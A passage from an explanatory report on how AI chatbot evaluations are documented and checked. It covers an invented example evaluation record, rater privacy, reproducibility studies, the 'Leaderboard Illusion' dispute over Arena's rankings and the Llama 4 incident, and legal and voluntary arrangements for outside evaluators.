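- how the researchers validated its answers and traced them to evidence

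A report should also record the date of the run, because a company can update a model without changing its name. It should also record whether the researchers used any of the human-labelled subset to improve the prompt because, as explained earlier, reusing those items makes a correction based on them too small.

### An example record

Suppose a housing charity compares two chatbots, A and B, that answer tenants' legal questions. It combines votes from housing advisers, verdicts from a judge model and an automated check of whether each answer cites current law. Everything in this record is invented, including the judge model:

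| Entry | Record | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 questions, drawn at random from 6,400 that tenants sent in spring 2026 | Whether the questions resemble those the reader cares about |
| Raters | 12 housing advisers with at least two years' experience; none worked on either chatbot | Whether they could recognise legal errors, and whether they had a stake in the result |
| Recruitment | Email to 40 advice centres; 13 people chosen at random from 31 volunteers | How the panel might differ from other advisers |
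| Training | 45 minutes, then ten practice pairs that do not count | Whether raters had a chance to settle what "better" meant |
| Pay | £24 an hour, including training; median of four minutes per pair | Whether the pay was fair and the pace realistic |
| Ratings per item | Three votes (A, B or tie) on each of 200 random pairs; chatbots' names hidden | Whether the human sample was random and large enough |
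| Exclusions | Rater R07, with a median of 25 seconds per pair; the minimum was one minute. R13 rated the same 50 pairs instead | Whether removing someone changed the winner: with R07's votes, A's final score is 54% instead of 55% |
| Judge model | ExampleJudge 2, version of 14 July 2026, run on 20 August with randomness set to zero and each pair in both orders; full prompt in the appendix, written using 60 other pairs | Whether the same model gives the same verdicts, and whether the test pairs influenced the prompt |
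| Aggregation | Majority of three votes, or a tie if there is no majority; a tie is half a win; PPI++ combines the votes with the judge's verdicts | Whether another reasonable rule would give a different result |
| Preference result | A's win rate is 56% from people, and from the judge 60% on the same pairs and 64% on the other 800. With a PPI++ weight of 0.5, the estimate is 58% (95% interval 52–64%) | The arithmetic, and how far the judge moved the result |
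| Composite weights | 75% preference, 25% legal citations, on which A's win rate is 46% | Whether the weights decided the winner |
| Dates | Charity published the one-minute minimum, aggregation rule and weights on 3 August, before any ratings | Whether it could have chosen them to suit the results |
| Funder | The charity, with £5,000 from the developer of chatbot A, which saw no results before publication | Who had an interest in the outcome |

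A reader can reproduce the main result from this table. The human win rate plus half the difference between the judge's two averages is 56% + 0.5 × (64% − 60%) = 58%. The final score is 0.75 × 58% + 0.25 × 46% = 55%. Chatbot B would win only if the citation check had a weight above two-thirds, so someone who doubled the charity's 25% weight would still choose A.

The developer's £5,000 is a reason to check the table for choices that could have favoured chatbot A, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong. For instance, excluding R07 helped A by one point, but A would have led anyway, and the charity had set the time limit in advance.

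The pay entry is useful because it includes the time. Fifty pairs at four minutes each take three hours and 20 minutes, so with training a typical adviser worked for just over four hours and earned £98. If the charity had paid £10 for 50 pairs and not reported the time, readers could not have worked out that this was £3 an hour.

With a file of individual votes and a code for each rater, readers could remove one adviser at a time to see whether A's lead depends on a single person, or apply a different aggregation rule. They can do neither with only the 56% average. The file also needs the judge's verdict on every pair, so that readers can see whether the judge was wrong more often about one chatbot than the other.

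A record like this fits on a page or two. Mei and colleagues use their own audit to show that a single paragraph can hold most of the essentials, but that paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, while their methods section gives 81%. Researchers are less likely to contradict themselves if they keep one record and copy every figure from it.

### Protecting the raters

The main objection to detailed records is that they can expose the people in them. An employer might see that an adviser worked slowly or often disagreed with colleagues. Someone who labelled hate speech might face harassment over their answers. Díaz and colleagues warn researchers who publish demographic information to take extra care that it doesn't make raters identifiable.

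In a small group, people can be identified even after their names are removed. Suppose the charity published each of its 12 advisers' gender, age band and region, with two genders, three age bands and four regions, making 24 possible combinations. If all the combinations were equally likely, each adviser would have a (23/24)¹¹, or 63%, chance of having a unique one, so on average seven or eight of the 12 would be unique. If only one adviser was a woman over 50 from the north-east, a colleague who knew she had taken part could look up all of her votes. If the charity published only age, in two bands, almost every adviser would share a description with several others.

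Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues on online attacks as an example of thorough reporting. The paper describes 14 raters by nationality, gender, age band, languages and ethnicity. These details show that the raters knew the languages and cultures in question, which is essential for judging insults. But several of the ethnic groups have only one member, so a person who knew the team might recognise those raters. The paper gives separate totals for each trait without linking them, which is much safer than giving a row for each rater.

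Researchers can keep most of the value of a record while reducing the risk:

- *Rater codes.* Give each person a random code such as R07, store the list of names separately, and use new codes for each study. An account number from a crowdwork platform is a poor code because it could connect someone's answers across studies.
- *Broad bands.* Publish age as "under 40" or "40 and over" instead of a birth year, and merge groups that have only a few members.
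- *Separate files.* Publish the votes with rater codes, and the demographic information only as totals.

Separate files prevent outsiders from recalculating the ranking for each group. The researchers can publish those group results themselves, provided each group is large enough that its result does not reveal one person's answers. They could also let other researchers use the full data under an agreement not to identify anyone.

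Consent has to cover publication as well as the work. Díaz and colleagues recommend telling raters before they accept a task how the researchers will store and publish their data, especially when it includes sensitive information. Their template also includes a question about whether raters can withdraw their data. Withdrawal requires the list that connects names to codes, but destroying that list is one of the best protections against a leak. Researchers can resolve this conflict by letting raters withdraw until a stated date, then deleting the list and publishing the file. Publication should wait until then because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded.

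Sometimes the best way to protect raters is not to collect a trait. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want studies of subjective topics to report relevant traits such as age, gender and political orientation, but they say this should not push researchers to collect sensitive data when doing so is unnecessary, unsafe or unethical. A good test is whether any plausible answer would change how a reader interprets the results. Raters' politics could matter in a study of political bias, but not in one that checks whether a translated washing-machine manual is accurate. Even a relevant trait, such as sexual orientation in a country that criminalises homosexuality, may be too dangerous to record.

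Teams can sometimes ask raters about their experiences instead of their identity. In a worked example by Díaz and colleagues, an imaginary team building a dataset of toxic tweets selects raters who have experienced online harassment, defined broadly. This experience is closer to what the team needs to know about than ethnicity or religion, but disclosing it can be painful, so raters should be free not to answer.

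When researchers decide not to collect a trait, the record should give the decision and the reason, for example "religion: not collected, because it was not relevant to the task". Readers can then disagree with the choice, which they cannot do if the entry is missing. Privacy is a much weaker reason for leaving out pay, because an hourly rate that applies to everyone does not identify anyone. The researchers behind the DICES safety dataset withheld the amount for that reason.

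## Can outsiders check a published result?

An outsider can check a result by recomputing the score from released judgements, by repeating the study with new raters, or by finding out who had an interest in the outcome. A result that passes one check may still fail another. For example, a correctly calculated score may depend on an unusual panel, and new raters may confirm a result that the organisation picked as the best of several.

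### Repeating studies with new raters

The ReproHum project asked language-research labs in many countries to repeat published human evaluations. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues report that only 13% of the papers they examined had low enough practical barriers and enough obtainable information to be considered for repeating. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. In *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023), Reiter says that most authors were unable or unwilling to give details of their experiments.

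The project first tried to copy every detail of the original studies but found this infeasible. In any case, an evaluation's findings should hold despite small differences in procedure. In later studies, when a detail was missing, the organisers agreed on a sensible substitute and gave it to every lab repeating that experiment.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together 26 experiments that labs repeated once or twice between 2023 and 2025. Its main measure, CV\*, is a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. When an experiment was repeated once, CV\* is almost exactly the gap between the two scores as a percentage of their average, after shifting the rating scale to start at zero. For example, one system scored 4.71 for readability in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat, on a scale from 1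 to 5. Subtracting 1 gives 3.71 and 2.85, and the gap of 0.86 is 26% of their average.

Belz and colleagues rate reproducibility as good when CV\* is up to about 10, medium from 10 to 30 and poor above that. By that standard, reproducibility was good in nine of the 26 experiments, medium in 12 and poor in five.

A change in scores need not change the conclusion. The new readability raters were harsher on all three systems but put them in the same order. These are the six experiments from 2025:

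| What raters judged | Raters (original, then repeats) | CV\* | System pairs in the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7, 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning | Unknown, 120, 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6, both times |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5, 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Whether restyled sentences kept the meaning | 6, 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4, 4, 4 | 33.9 | 1 of 1, then 0 of 1 |
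| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2, 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

Altogether, the repeats confirmed the order of 29 of 41 pairs (71%), compared with about half expected by chance. The question with the clearest right answer had the worst result. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's. In the repeat, the figures were 57% and 54%. Two raters are too few for a task that requires specialist knowledge or careful searching.

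Experiments tended to repeat better when they had more raters, offered few possible answers, or asked raters to compare outputs instead of scoring each separately. The two worst results came from asking raters to count things, such as contradicted facts. But these features often occur together, and three of the good results came from panels of only three people, so 26 experiments can't show which feature matters most.

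When human raters' results conflicted, Belz and colleagues gave the same task to language models. The models ranked the definition-writing systems in the same order as the original raters had, which the researchers take as a sign that the original result was closer to the truth. This is modest evidence, because models and raters can share a bias.

The 26 experiments probably make the field look better than it is, because their authors agreed to take part and supplied detailed information. Belz and colleagues expect the 2025 edition to be the last.

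### When the raw judgements don't give the published score

Recomputing a score can also fail, even though it should be easier than recruiting new raters. Belz and Thomson (2024), in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe a study in which people ranked three systems' explanations of fact-checks. Two labs recalculated each system's average rank from the raw responses, but their results matched neither the published figures nor each other. The labs also needed the exact steps, such as how to treat ties or missing answers, so code should accompany the data.

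### The charges against Arena

Arena has released data and code, and outsiders have audited it in detail. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the battles came from Arena's public releases. The paper discloses that several of its researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. It makes four main charges.

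Arena let some companies test many unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the website and looked for hidden models in them, partly by using models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs.

Developers receive unequal amounts of data from Arena. A developer that connects its model to Arena receives the prompts users send to that model and can learn from them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On their busiest days, the most frequently shown Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for Reka, a small developer.

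The researchers trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of the training data came from Arena. They tested them on ArenaHard, which uses a judge model to evaluate answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts. The version trained without Arena data beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on the exam benchmark MMLU fell slightly, which suggests that the model had adapted to Arena's prompts rather than improved in general.

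Arena removed some models without announcing it. It officially listed 47 models as retired, but 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles. A retired model is never compared with newer models or tested on newer kinds of prompt, so its old results can distort every model's rating. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

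### Arena's reply

Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

The main disagreement is about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and give about 100 points for ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. These figures conflict, because testing more variants should help more. Arena objects that the simulation's spread of model quality was arbitrary. It puts the gain at about 11 points for the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and says the gain disappears as new votes arrive.

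A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for the part that is due to luck. If a model wins half of 3,000 votes, its rating has a standard error of about six points. Suppose a company tests several identical copies and publishes the highest score:

| Identical copies tested | Average overstatement of the published score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points |
| 10 | 10 points |
| 27 | 13 points |
| 50 | 14 points |

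Ties would reduce these figures a little. Gains of this size are far below 100 points but still matter near the top of the leaderboard, where scores are close. If Arena keeps the old votes, new ones remove the overstatement only gradually. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes.

Arena says that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. That is reasonable if "better" means better liked by Arena's voters. But the comparison is still unfair to a company that tested only one variant, because the company that tested 27 had more chances to find a popular one.

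Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replies that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Arena is right, but Singh and colleagues are also right that a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

On favouritism, Arena says any developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. It helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, including vision models, in early 2025, and says this was two to three times as many as labs like xAI and OpenAI tested. Arena also denies having a secret policy, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The version of those rules published by LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the site, restricted the leaderboard to publicly released models. But in the same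 reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the rules had not been clear enough.

The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena says Singh and colleagues claimed that open-source models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and gives its own figure of 40.9% for open models. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, with 8.9% of the data, separately from open-weight models, with 29.7%. The two groups add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

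Arena is right that the 112% gain was not measured on its leaderboard, since no people voted in that experiment. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. However, a correlation across ordinary models doesn't show how much real voters would reward a model trained on Arena's prompts.

Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. Its vote weighting can correct the ranking for this, but it can't give the other developers the prompts they missed. Arena does not dispute the count of 27 Meta variants in its reply.

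### Llama 4 and the rules that followed

The best-known failure came shortly before the paper, in April 2025, when a version of Meta's Llama 4 called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental ranked second on Arena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the released model. The released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies that voters had seen.

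Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement. Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles, added the released version of Meta's model to the site, and said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to voters. Arena also promised to change its rules.

Recomputing the score would not have revealed the problem, because the votes were real and the formula was the usual one. Outsiders needed to know whether the model in the battles was the one they could download.

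Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published in May, a new model's score was provisional until it had 2,000 votes cast after its release, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel beforehand. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of 30 April 2026, extends this to every model tested anonymously before release, but requires "enough" votes instead of 2,000. A developer that launches a model early on Arena must now confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the public version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.

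Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has adopted some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted. Developers get private results and can withdraw an unreleased model |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit; Arena's capacity is the only constraint |
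| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones can appear more often |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

The most important recommendation is to publish every score. Arena's rules still let a company test many variants and release its favourite. Publishing only the number of variants tested would be a useful compromise, because readers could estimate how much of the gain was due to luck and developers would not have to reveal unfinished products.

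### What outsiders can recompute now

Anyone can download Arena's ranking code and run it on released votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes one release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, each with the models' names, both replies and the vote. Outsiders can use it to test Arena's choices, such as whether to count votes from later rounds of a conversation. After voting, users can continue a conversation with two new models that see the previous winner's reply, and about 30% of the votes come from these later rounds. Including them lowered every Gemini model's score and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. An outsider who doubts that these votes are a fair test can refit the ranking without them.

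Reproducing the current leaderboard is harder. In its May 2025 policy, LMArena promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July that year. In its 2026 policy, Arena commits to sharing only "a fraction of the data" but still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. With a fraction, outsiders can check that the code works and that the ratings are roughly right, but they can't confirm the exact published ratings or find out whether the missing votes differ from the released ones.

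Arena has also published the full history of its leaderboards. Outsiders can see when a model's score or rank changed, but they can't tell why without the votes.

The dataset that LMSYS (2023) released had an anonymous code for each user, but the main fields listed for the 2025 release include a code for each session and none for each person. One session contains 118 votes, and an outsider can remove it to see whether the ranking changes. But if one enthusiast voted in 50 sessions, the votes would appear to come from 50 people. A random code for each voter would solve this, although it would also make it easier to link one person's conversations to each other.

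The factuality ranking is even harder to check. Arena displays a sample of the claims but doesn't say in its announcement who made the "verified factuality annotations" that it uses to adjust the fact-checker's probabilities, how many there are or how often the annotators agreed. If the annotators were experts who consulted original sources, the adjustment could correct the fact-checker's mistakes, but if they relied on the same web pages as the search agents, they could repeat the same errors. Publishing a random sample of the annotated claims, with the evidence for each, would let outsiders check the annotations without recreating the whole system.

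### Who pays Arena

Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks and to other businesses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that annualised revenue from this service had passed $30 million. By June it was $100 million. Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service rather than on recurring subscriptions.

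Arena says it is neutral because it treats all models the same in evaluation and users' votes decide the outcome. Once it starts testing a public model, it can't pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. In a message about Arena's revenue in *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos, its chief executive and co-founder, calls the site "a free and independent platform" that voters help to sustain.

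These rules protect against some kinds of favouritism. A company can't buy a vote count or hide a bad result for a model that is already public. The rules offer less protection where Arena uses its own judgement, such as in setting the factuality weight, choosing which models to show more often, and deciding how many private variants it has room to test. Outsiders have the most reason to examine those decisions, though the weaker protection isn't evidence of favouritism.

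Arena's paying customers can check more than the public can. SiliconANGLE reports that the paid service includes samples of the underlying feedback, which a developer can use to verify its results. When Arena tests an unreleased model, it also shares conversation data with the developer to help improve the model. Companies that test more models therefore still learn more about Arena's users, which was one of Singh and colleagues' complaints.

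Arena's critics have interests too. Cohere, for example, would benefit from rules that limit its larger rivals. A declared interest is a reason to check a paper's data and assumptions. Both sides of this dispute made claims that the published figures don't fully support.

### What the law requires

The law does little to fill these gaps. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its chapter on the most capable models commits signatories to using qualified evaluation teams, involving independent outside evaluators unless an exception applies, and reporting their tests to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks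 and report serious incidents.

None of the three requires a company to publish who its raters were, what it paid them or how it aggregated their judgements. All three mainly address severe risks, so a developer can comply fully and still advertise a preference score with no evaluator record. They also regulate developers, so they don't cover an independent leaderboard such as Arena.

Some developers have agreed to give outside evaluators more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each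 with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Under both arrangements, outsiders have to trust the assessor about evidence they can't see, so a report is easier to judge if it states what the company removed and whether the assessor thinks the removal affects the conclusion.
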